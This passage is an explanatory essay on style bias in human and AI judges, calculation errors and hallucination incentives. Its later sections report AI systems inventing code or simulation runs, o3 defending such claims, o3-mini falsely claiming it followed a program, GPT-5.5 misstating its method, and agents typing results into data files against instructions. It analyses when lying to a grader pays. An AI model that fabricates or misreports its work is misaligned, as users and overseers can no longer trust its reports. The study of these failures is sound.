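*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the tone of answers by giving models hidden instructions. In one condition the model had to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well, and in another it had to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked which kinds of error each answer contained.

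A change of tone can also change how many mistakes a model makes. The researchers therefore annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared the crowdworkers' error rates with their own. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

Cautious wording even made answers look worse than they were. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers in the models' normal tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues also varied how complicated the language was, but this had no significant effect on the number of factual errors that crowdworkers reported.

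This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose the tone. However, the models wrote a new answer for each tone, so the content changed too. The result also depends on the researchers' own annotations, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased.

Factual errors also had little influence on how much people liked an answer. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered these ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although this part of the study can't show which caused which. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues (2023), in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors but people still preferred its answers to human ones 39% of the time.

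### AI reviewers and hedged claims

Style can also affect the scores that LLM judges give, although they don't experience processing fluency as people do. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 504 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways, with instructions to keep every claim, number and citation. Two versions differed in how confident they sounded. The other two imitated the vocabulary and sentence structure of native and non-native English writers, without adding grammatical mistakes.

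The confident and cautious versions differed in their use of hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and boosters such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". In the confident style, the sample-size answer would be "the test needs 1,900 users per group", and in the cautious style, "the test appears to need around 1,900 users per group". Six language models reviewed the versions one at a time and gave each an overall rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how often one version of a paper scored higher than the other, and the remaining cases were ties.

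| AI reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Native style higher | Non-native style higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

All six reviewers significantly favoured the confident version, and none had a significant preference between native and non-native style. The native and non-native rewrites were different enough for a preference to appear, because when the researchers told the reviewers to give substantial weight to writing style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

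On specific criteria, native style mainly affected clarity, as it should. Confident wording is more worrying because it raised the scores for soundness, significance and evidence with all six reviewers, even though both versions reported the same experiments. With 4.5 as the threshold for acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and the reverse happened for 2.8%.

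Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings averaged 4.68 for the originals, 4.58 for the confident versions and 4.17 for the cautious ones. However, the cautious versions also differed much more from the originals, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude.

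A penalty for hedging isn't purely a bias, because the claim that a method "may" work is weaker than the claim that it works, and a reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. An automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965, which suggests that hedging changed the meaning slightly more than confident wording did. But both versions reported the same results, so it is hard to justify scoring the cautious ones lower on evidence.

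For technical answers, a penalty like this would discourage honesty about uncertainty. Suppose a second model gives the manager the correct figure of 3,840 but adds that it has not run a simulation and that she may want to run one to confirm the figure. This answer is better than the first model's, but it contains hedges that the first model avoided by inventing a simulation.

A model can agree with human reviewers and still favor confident wording. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average human score than individual human reviewers' scores were. It also had the largest preference for confident wording, choosing the confident version seven times as often as the cautious one.

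### Longer reports, tables and precise figures

For LLM judges, the evidence on length is weaker than the evidence on confidence because it is correlational. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted answers into five groups by length and compared human scores with those from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. The models seldom gave long answers low scores, a pattern the researchers did not find in the human ratings. They interpret this inconsistently, writing in the introduction that LLM judges have no significant length bias and in the conclusion that they tend to favour longer answers. When GPT-4o scored correctness and informativeness separately, it also tended to favour answers with rarer words, which resembles the French voters' preference for varied vocabulary.

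Researchers can study influences other than length by comparing texts of similar length. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for deep research reports, which AI agents write after many web searches. The benchmark contains 866 reports in 331 comparisons, each between two, three or four reports on the same question. Within each comparison, lengths were supposed to differ by no more than 10%, excluding web addresses, and reports with very different scores were left out to keep the task difficult.

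The correct rankings come from two earlier benchmarks that have a detailed rubric for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against these rubrics, and annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them checked the rankings. The annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The judges under test did not see the rubrics. The table shows how often five of the 19 judges picked the best report.

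| Judge | Best of two | Best of three | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 60% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81% | 85% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The last judge in the list is a reward model, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train other models. Reward models mostly did worse than the larger general-purpose models. GPT-4.1's 92% may be slightly inflated because the researchers had used GPT-4.1 in an early stage of scoring some of the reports.

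Judges were much more accurate when they compared reports than when they scored each one separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points on pairs. With separate scoring, Qwen3-235B Instruct's accuracy fell to 52.5%, little better than guessing. Separate scores clustered at values such as 80 and 85 out of 100, so reports of different quality often tied. But when judges compared reports, changing the order moved accuracy by up to 7 points.

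These accuracies measure agreement with the rubrics, which don't test whether a report is true. One set of rubrics covers comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, and the other covers whether the report includes particular ideas. A judge could therefore do very well on this benchmark without checking any of the numbers in a report.

Liu and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 52 wrong verdicts, from cases chosen because they were hard. They write that dense tables and numerical data often "intimidated" the judges, who overlooked whether the data were correct or traceable. Their counts support this less strongly than the wording suggests. In 63.5% of the verdicts, the judge used different criteria from the rubric. Overlooking missing or invented sources accounted for only four verdicts (7.7%), as did preferring length and visible structure. When a language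 model classified all the wrong verdicts, the shares for these two causes were 8.8% and 5.5%.

Individual cases still show how the mistake happens. One question was about neural networks that keep learning over time. The better report had 40 real references, while the other had none but mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and a 2025 paper in a well-known journal. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the second report. Its explanation included praise for the report's specificity and a warning that the citations might not be real. The invented simulation in the sample-size answer has the same kind of detail, with 10,000 runs and a power of 80.2%.

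In another case, DeepSeek-V3 compared two reports on a technical standard for connecting AI systems to tools. It chose the one with diagrams, code, section headings and performance figures, and cited only these features as reasons. The performance figures came from a single blog post, while the other report cited the official specification. The chosen report was also about four times as long, so the length filter seems to have missed this pair.

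A judge can also reject a correct number because it looks implausible. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave the same accurate box-office figure for the film *Nezha 2*, 154.46 *yi* yuan, or about $2.1 billion. Qwen3-235B misread the unit *yi* (a hundred million) as a billion, converted the figure to $21.5 billion, and labeled it fabricated. It flagged the figure in only one of the two reports.

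## Why do the numbers in long technical answers go wrong?

A language model writes numbers the same way it writes words, by predicting what comes next. After "the test needs about", for example, a round number in the low thousands reads naturally. The model may have calculated the number first, in writing or in its internal processing, but it can also write a plausible figure without completing a calculation. Unless it uses a calculator or runs a program, no separate step determines the number.

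The figure in the sample-size answer is wrong because it includes the variance of only one group. The test measures two conversion rates, and chance affects both, so the formula adds the variances of the two groups. Leaving one out roughly halves the result. Each sample size in the table is 7.84 times the variance, divided by 0.0004.

| Variance counted | Value | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, as the formula requires | 0.1956 | 3,834 |
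| One group, using the average of the two variances | 0.0978 | 1,917 |
| Old page only | 0.09 | 1,764 |
| New page only | 0.1056 | 2,070 |

The answer's "about 1,900" is 1,917 rounded. A figure of this size would be correct if the shop already knew that the old page converts exactly 10% of visitors and tested only the new page. It would then need about 1,850 visitors, so someone who has planned that kind of test could easily find 1,900 reasonable.

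### How one slip spreads

Long calculations fail more often than short ones even if every step is equally reliable. If each of k steps has an independent probability p of being right, then:

P(all steps right) = pᵏ

Small improvements in accuracy per step matter a great deal over many steps. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99.9% per step increases the chance that twenty steps all succeed from 67% to 98%.

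The steps in a real calculation aren't independent. A model that gets a unit wrong may repeat the mistake throughout a problem, so errors cluster in some calculations, and more calculations are entirely correct than the formula predicts. A model can also correct an earlier mistake. The 67% figure shows how quickly small error rates compound, but it doesn't predict how often a particular model will fail.

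A wrong value also spreads to everything the model calculates from it. Suppose the sample-size answer also gave a total of 3,800 visitors for the test, and a duration of eight days for a shop with 500 visitors a day. Both figures follow correctly from 1,900, but both are wrong, because the test needs about 7,680 visitors and just over fifteen days. Factual precision would fall from 10 of 12 claims to 10 of 14, or 71%, even though the model had made no further mistake. The coherence score should not fall, because the new figures agree with each other and with the sample size.

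### Why training rewards guesses

A model may write a doubtful figure instead of admitting that it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such confident errors to the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later training adjusts it to give useful answers.

For pretraining, they compare writing a response with an easier task, deciding whether a given response is valid. Half of the test cases for this second task are valid and half are random errors. They prove that:

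error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of plausible but wrong ones, and δ, which is usually small after pretraining, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A person's birthday has 364 plausible wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misjudged 30% of the test cases about birthdays, it would write a false birthday at least 59% of the time, ignoring δ. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

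Facts that appear only once in the training data are especially hard for a model to get right. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Unlike a birthday, a calculation follows a rule that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues attribute calculation errors to a model that is poorly suited to the task. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One difficulty is that the model receives the word as a few chunks of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and correctly finds one D. Kalai and colleagues add that web search helps with missing facts but may not help with miscalculations.

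Their explanation for later training applies to facts and calculations alike. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. A penalty L for each wrong answer changes the incentive. If an answer has probability p of being right:

expected score = p − L(1 − p)

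Answering beats declining, which scores 0, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving the right sample size. Without a penalty, it earns 0.4 points on average by answering. With a penalty of 3, it loses 1.4 points on average and would do better to decline. (The 2025 paper pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, although its own formula gives 3. People, too, can write a correct formula and then a number that doesn't follow from it.)

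Factual precision has the opposite fault, since a model can leave out the sample size and lose nothing.

The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), corrects the penalty to 3 and adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

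Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. They declined more often when the stated reward for declining was higher, but not nearly often enough.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that incentives are the main cause. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most language models, continues patterns in text and cannot tell whether a continuation is true. Where its training data are sparse, it fills the gap with something that fits the pattern. On their account, better scoring can change a model's style but can't make it recognize what it doesn't know. They cite their earlier experiments, in which a "Licensing Oracle" prevented all false answers. The oracle is an outside program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks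 those that fail.

This account describes the sample-size error well, since 1,900 fits the paragraph whether or not it is true. But Ackermann and Emanuilov go too far when they write that a transformer has no mechanism for withholding an answer. They concede that a model can learn to decline as one more pattern of text, and the models in the *Nature* experiment adjusted how often they declined. The oracle experiment shows that an outside check can work where the store covers the subject, but it doesn't show that every other remedy must fail. On calculations, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a fixed set of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucination entirely if it declined everything else.

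Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that current scoring rewards guesses but warns that frequent refusals would make chatbots unpleasant to use. This problem matters less for a sample size than for an obscure birthday, because a model with a calculator can work out the sample size instead of refusing to answer.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both limited ability and incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. For calculations, researchers can at least measure ability directly.

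### What models can calculate

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested language models' calculations in atmospheric science. Their benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench, has 436 problems from 13 textbooks, on subjects from cloud formation to air pollution. For each problem, the model writes a short Python program, which is run and scored only on the number it returns. That number must be within 5% of the reference answer, and if a problem asks for several quantities, all of them must pass. Under this rule, a sample size of 3,834 would pass and 1,900 would fail.

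The researchers checked the reference answers with unusual care. Models from three developers solved each problem independently, and their results had to match the textbook's answer or, if the textbook gave none, each other. An expert then redid the calculation. The researchers also edited 169 of the problems to remove formulas and constants that gave too much away. On those problems, the strongest of four models then scored 1.8 points lower and a small one 18.5 points lower, so the original wording had been helping weak models most.

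Across 16 configurations of nine models, accuracy ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B, released in 2024, to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering). Memorised answers probably don't explain the high scores, because no configuration did significantly worse when the researchers changed the numbers in 346 problems, though the test could have missed a drop of less than about two points.

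They also had six configurations solve the same problems in prose, with no code.

| Configuration | With code | In prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 79.4% | 80.3% |

The differences are at most about three points, and two of the differences favour prose. About half a point of GPT-5.5's two-point gain with reasoning came from three very long problems on which it sometimes ran out of space before reaching an answer in prose. Code therefore does little to improve a capable model's average accuracy. A program runs a wrong method exactly as written, so if a model's program used the variance of only one group, it would return 1,917 every time.

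### From the right formula to the wrong number

Code did help on particular problems, and these show how prose calculations fail. The table gives wrong answers from models writing in prose.

| Quantity | Answer in prose | Correct answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter of a particle with two charges | 178.7 nm | 151.6 nm | The equation needs repeated approximation, and the model stopped after one pass |
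| Speed of a large ocean wave | 41.0 m/s | −24.3 m/s | The model recalled a formula that lacks one term and the minus sign |
| Flow of moisture near a droplet | +0.00015 | −0.00015 | The model wrote the law with its minus sign, then reported only the size |
| Height at which rising air forms fog | 0.62 km | 0.76 km | The model used a rule of thumb that ignores a change in the dew point |

Ran and colleagues point out that nothing in a prose derivation forces a model to calculate the formula it has just written. The model also failed to do this in the sample-size answer, where the formula has two variances but the result reflects only one. In a program, the line with the formula usually produces the answer, so the two are less likely to differ. Even so, in all these cases some models made the same mistake in their programs.

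The researchers inspected the hardest problems and found several recurring kinds of error. In long chains of multiplication with mixed units, models confused units or dropped a factor, which made every later step wrong too. In problems with several chemical reactions, they often wrote each reaction correctly but lost track of the total, so matter appeared or disappeared between steps. Ran and colleagues call this failed conservation bookkeeping, and it can happen even in short calculations.

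Other errors began before the arithmetic. Models used formulas outside their valid range or misremembered a coefficient. They confused related quantities, such as radius and diameter, or the number of particles and their mass. Some calculated a wave's amplitude when the question asked for its height from trough to peak, which is twice as large. Models also stopped too early in calculations that must be repeated until the result settles, as in the particle example. Accuracy was lowest in cloud physics, at 76.1% on average, and the subjects with lower accuracy had more problems that need repeated calculation, exponentials or several answers.

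### When the usual method no longer applies

The best models now calculate well, and most of their remaining errors come from choosing the wrong method. Ran and colleagues tested this with 67 trap tasks, each of which changes one detail of an ordinary problem so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. They calculated that wrong answer in advance, so a model that returns the exact number has almost certainly used the usual method without accounting for the change.

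One original problem has an "east wind", which blows from the east and warms the air. The trap version changes this to an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east and cools the air. In 8 of 27 runs (nine configurations, three runs each), models gave the sign that was correct for the original problem.

A harder trap is to find the speed at which two balls rolling towards each other just miss, given that the Earth's rotation deflects them slightly. The balls are too large relative to the distance between them for the usual approximation to work, but 18 of the 27 runs returned exactly the number that approximation gives.

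Another mistake resembles the sample-size error. The formula needs the flow of heat at the ground, but the problem supplies an average over a layer of air, which is half the ground value. In one run, GPT-5.5 correctly labelled the number as a layer average in a code comment, then used it in the formula as the ground value.

The researchers counted failures only on traps whose original version the same model had solved, to separate this weakness from a general lack of ability. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with reasoning, failed 3% of these traps, while the small Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning failed 36%. Traps that push an approximation outside its valid range were the hardest. Across all configurations, models solved 42% of them, compared with 87% of traps about averages.

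The 3% probably makes the models look better than they are. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it when reasoning carefully. Strong models also make some of the same mistakes. On one ordinary problem about gravity, 27 of 48 attempts across all the configurations returned the same wrong value, so agreement between models would have made the error look correct. And textbook problems with a single correct answer leave out much of the judgement that real work requires.

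### How multiple choice hides wrong numbers

A high score on a technical exam may overstate a model's ability to calculate. Ran and colleagues took 670 multiple-choice questions from an older benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, and compared how models did with the four options and without them. They made two allowances in favour of the models that had to calculate. They accepted answers within 20%, and they corrected the multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses:

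corrected score = (p − ¼) / (1 − ¼)

GPT-5.5 chose the right option 80.1% of the time, or 73.5% after correcting for guessing. Without the options, 53.0% of its answers were within 20% of the correct value, which is 20.5 points below the corrected score. Across six models, this gap ranged from 20 to 39 points.

Some of this came from faulty answer keys. The 670 questions are variations on 67 templates, 19 of which the researchers judged defective. A wrong key penalises a model that calculates correctly, but a model given the answer options can often still pick the expected one. The table shows the three models for which the researchers could repeat the comparison without the defective questions.

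| Model | Gap on all questions | Gap without defective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 30.8 points | 15.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.5 points | 12.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 38.3 points | 26.7 points |

Multiple choice therefore inflated accuracy by 12 to 39 points, depending on the model and on whether the defective questions count. The responses show that this happens partly because models often calculate a wrong value, find that it isn't among the options and pick the nearest one. If the sample-size question offered 3,840, 7,700, 15,000 and 30,000, a model that had calculated 1,900 could choose 3,840 and get full marks.

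### Errors in finance and medicine

Small models make much simpler mistakes than those in the trap tasks. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of financial questions, Mistral-7B gave a number for every problem and was right on 29%. It reported a fall from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion (−9.44%) as a rise of 6.83%, and got none of the quarterly or yearly changes right. The newer Ministral 3 8B reached 72%, but every wrong answer it gave about a change was missing the minus sign. GPT-5 did far better than either. Python made no errors and was about 1.9 million times faster than GPT-5. The study's system uses code for every figure it displays.

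Some financial errors produce plainly impossible numbers. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes scores that were supposed to be the average of two indicators but did not fall between them, as if the average of 6 and 8 were 9.

When stronger models get a number wrong, it is more often because they started from the wrong inputs. Textbook problems state the inputs, but in practice a model has to find them. According to *CIFQA* (2026), the main errors of leading models on financial questions include choosing the wrong interest rate and miscounting dates, as well as numerical drift over several steps. A calculator would fix the drift but would not correct the interest rate.

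*MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tested 23 models on 118 medical calculation tasks in which the model receives a vague request, must look up a patient's data in a database and has tools available. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a calculation accuracy of 33.92%, far below the 97.6% on textbook problems. Models misremembered medical knowledge, made arithmetic mistakes and often failed to use the tools. Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

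Low scores can also come from errors in the test itself. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audits an older medical benchmark and documents more than 20 errors in its official calculators, including wrong coefficients and typing mistakes that set parts of a score to zero. Several changed the reference answers, so a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

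## What happens when a model reports a calculation it did not run?

The sample-size answer reports a simulation that the model never ran. Researchers have found similar false claims about what a model did in chats from as early as 2023, and more recently in work by agents that could have run the code.

A model can give a number without running any code and still be honest about it. The table shows four ways the manager's answer might have come about.

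| | What the manager reads | What the model did | Is its account of the work false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | "Probably around 4,000 per group, but I haven't calculated it" | Guessed | No |
| Silent mental calculation | "The test needs about 3,840 per group" | Worked out the figure without writing the steps | No, it gives no account |
| Misstated method | "Adding both variances, the formula gives 1,900" | Counted one variance | Yes |
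| Fabricated execution | "A simulation of 10,000 runs gave 80.2% power" | Ran nothing | Yes |

A lack of visible steps is poor evidence that a model did no calculation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models with its written reasoning switched off, including tasks that require an immediate numeric answer. But working out a figure internally is different from running a program, and readers will probably trust the number more if they believe a program produced it.

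### Why ordinary fact-checking misses these claims

A checker that searches the web for evidence of a simulation that a model reports will find none, whether or not the model ran it, because no web page records what a model did in a private conversation. The checker therefore gives the same verdict on an honest report and an invented one.

Repeating the work doesn't settle the matter either, because an invented result can be right. Suppose the answer had recommended the correct 3,840 users per group. A real simulation of 10,000 tests would then give a power close to 80%, with a standard error of:

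√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

About 95% of such simulations would give a figure between 79.2% and 80.8%. The invented 80.2% is well inside that range, so a manager who ran her own simulation would get a similar number and might conclude that the model had run one too. With 1,900 users, her simulation would show that 80.2% was wrong, but it wouldn't prove that the model ran nothing, since a real simulation with a bug could also have produced that figure.

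Graders can mark an answer wrong without noticing that the model never ran the calculation it reported. Ran and colleagues, whose benchmark of atmospheric calculations appeared in the last section, re-examined an older benchmark that instructed models to execute Python. Some of the recorded solutions described running code when no code had run. The older benchmark had graded them as ordinary calculation failures.

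### Invented output in everyday chats

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied a chatbot whose abilities they knew exactly. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, handled only text, and had no tools for running code or opening web pages. Language models screened 11,429 conversations about Python, and the researchers annotated 754 candidates by hand. In 84 of these, a user asked the chatbot to run code or provide its output.

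In some replies, the chatbot made up the output of code it had not run. When one user asked it to show the result of a program, it answered "Here's the result of running the above code" and added plausible output. Another user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. It wrote a script, followed by an "Output" block with two combinations. Both add up to 389, but one contains a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was in the user's list, so a working script could not have produced that output.

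Some users noticed when the chatbot invented a calculation. In a chess-style game, it claimed to be calling a random function to choose moves, and a suspicious user pressed it until it called the numbers "purely hypothetical examples". Other inventions passed without comment. Users could also overlook plainly impossible results. One asked for the effective temperature of the Earth, received 0.6 kelvin instead of the usual 255 kelvin, and went on to the next problem.

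The chatbot was more open about abilities that it could not easily fake. It explicitly said that it lacked the ability in 62.9% of the conversations where users wanted images or other non-text output, but in only 35.7% of those about running code and 25.3% of those about reading web pages. A text-only chatbot can't fake a picture convincingly, while fake program output is just more text. (The other 64.3% of the code conversations were not all fabrications. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and many of the remaining replies gave an unexplained answer or offered a script for the user to run.)

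Visible failure may also teach users what a chatbot can't do. Nobody in the data asked for non-text output in more than one conversation, but 10% of those who asked the chatbot to run code asked again in another conversation. O'Brien and colleagues caution that people whose requests visibly failed may instead have stopped using the service.

Later models could defend fabricated claims at length. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported on a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The version it tested had no tool for running code but claimed to have run some, and in 71 transcripts it claimed to have done so on its own laptop. Transluce wrote, in a line quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that o3 "elaborately justifies the fabrications when confronted by the user". Asking a model whether it really ran the code is therefore a weak check. The count of 71 transcripts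 doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### A program that the model had to follow exactly

ChatGPT showed users a summary of the reasoning of o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, which helps show how such a claim can arise. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini a short program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427 by trying 2, then 3, then 4 and so on. They told the model to carry out the program exactly as written and then say whether it had skipped any steps. A faithful run would find a factor on its 1,860th try, since 6,340,427 = 1,861 × 3,407.

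The model consistently failed to find the factors, and it often assured the user that it had skipped nothing. In the example Halstead and Westover describe, the reasoning summary shows the model reaching an answer through quick checks, recognising that it has broken the instructions, and, because it is confident in the answer, deciding to tell the user that it followed them. They chose this example because it was unusually blatant, and a summary is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Still, the example is hard to read as a simple mistake about what the model had done.

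A comment in the program implied that the number was prime. When the researchers removed it, o3-mini still almost always called the number prime, but was much less likely to claim it had run a full search. They suggest that a false claim is safest for a model when it expects the real procedure to give the same result, and that the comment had made o3-mini more confident that the number was prime.

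They then tried five versions of the prompt, about 30 times each, on two earlier OpenAI models. The table shows how many responses falsely claimed to have followed the program.

| Version of the prompt | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| States the expected output, which is wrong | 3 | 9 |
| The same, with a clearer question about skipped numbers | 9 | 30 |
| A comment calls the number prime | 12 | 26 |
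| No hint | 15 | 30 |
| No hint, and a separate part for the self-assessment | 22 | 28 |

Altogether, o1 made the false claim in 123 of about 150 runs, and o1-preview in 61 of about 150. (The post also gives overall rates of 27% and 6.7%, which don't match its table.) These counts don't support the explanation about the hint, because the third and fourth prompts differ only in the comment, and both models made slightly more false claims without it. The effect may be specific to o3-mini, or the small differences may be due to chance.

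### Cases where researchers could inspect the work

Ran and colleagues could check process claims directly because their own system ran any code the models wrote. They searched roughly 21,000 stored responses for statements that a machine had run a calculation and returned a result. The responses came from eight model configurations, each run three times on 436 problems in both code and prose versions.

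The search flagged 26 responses. Two automated annotators classified a response as fabricated if it stated as fact that the code had been run, and as honest if it hedged, stated a plan or worked by hand. Two experts then read the responses classified as fabricated, along with the code and its real output, and confirmed that ten were fabricated. Eight of the ten came from ClimateGPT, a pair of models specialised in climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. On two problems, a model produced the same fabrication in two separate runs.

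Ten in 21,000 is about one in 2,000, but this is a lower bound. A word-based search finds only the wordings its designers thought of. A search for phrases like "I ran the code", for instance, would miss "a simulation of 10,000 runs gave 80.2% power", which mentions neither code nor a machine. The search also excluded the models' reasoning and covered only six of the benchmark's 16 main configurations, plus the two ClimateGPT models. It found no fabricated runs by GPT-5.5, the strongest model it covered, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of these problems, so it probably had little need to invent a result.

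GPT-5.5 with reasoning misstated its method on a problem about how emissions from a factory spread on a "totally overcast night". The standard approach, a Gaussian-plume model, treats the emissions as a bell curve that widens as they travel downwind. Two coefficients set the sideways and vertical spread, and scientists have published several ways to calculate them. The problem required Turner's method. GPT-5.5 wrote that it used Turner's coefficients but calculated them with Briggs's method. The rest of its solution was correct, so a grader who read only the explanation would have concluded that it had followed the instructions.

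Only 2 of 48 attempts at this problem succeeded, and most models failed in other ways. Qwen-3.5-397B kept the first factor of a Briggs formula and invented the rest:

- Briggs's formula: σ = 0.08x(1 + 0.0001x)^(−1/2)
- Qwen's version: σ = 0.08x^0.90

Here x is the distance downwind and σ is the sideways spread, both in metres. At one kilometre, the real formula gives 76 metres and Qwen's gives 40. DeepSeek-V4-pro classed the air as stable because it was night, although cloud keeps the ground from cooling and makes the air neutral. This mistake was visible in its reasoning, so an expert could find it by reading the answer. To find GPT-5.5's mistake, a reader had to compare the explanation with the numbers in the calculation.

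Ran and colleagues write that the misreport made the answer look compliant. The misreport may not have been deliberate, though, because a model that misidentified Turner's coefficients would produce the same mismatch. It is also unclear whether the missing variance in the sample-size answer was deliberate.

AI agents that can run code may still fabricate results. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers by writing programs from scratch, running them and saving the results as data files. On several tasks, an agent wrote plausible simulation code that then produced an error, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent filled the data files with values from simplified formulas, hand-fitted curves or constants typed directly into the code, although the instructions explicitly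 prohibited typed-in results.

One task required a method that simulates many interacting quantum particles and improves its answer by sweeping back and forth through the system. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the figures bypassed the simulation and drew exponential curves with decay rates the agent typed in. The values in several important figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

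An agent in this position can imply that it ran the simulation just by submitting a data file in the requested format. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following the task instructions and 78% for understanding the method, but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. Fabrication was strongly associated with very low accuracy scores, although many inaccurate results came from ordinary programming errors. Comparison with reference data revealed the invented numbers in this benchmark, but a user who asks for a new result has no such data.

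### Why would a model invent a run?

Training may reward a model for reporting a calculation it did not run. Halstead and Westover focus on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI training method in which a second model, the grader, scores responses against written rules without seeing the reasoning that produced the responses. Suppose the user demanded a particular method, but the model used another and must answer soon. It can start again, admit the change, or claim to have used the requested method. If the grader can't tell whether the claim is true, it will tend to score the false claim above the admission.

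A simple calculation shows when lying pays. Suppose a response that claims the right method scores 1, an honest admission scores a, and the grader detects a false claim with probability q and then gives it 0. The false claim has the higher expected score if:

1 − q > a

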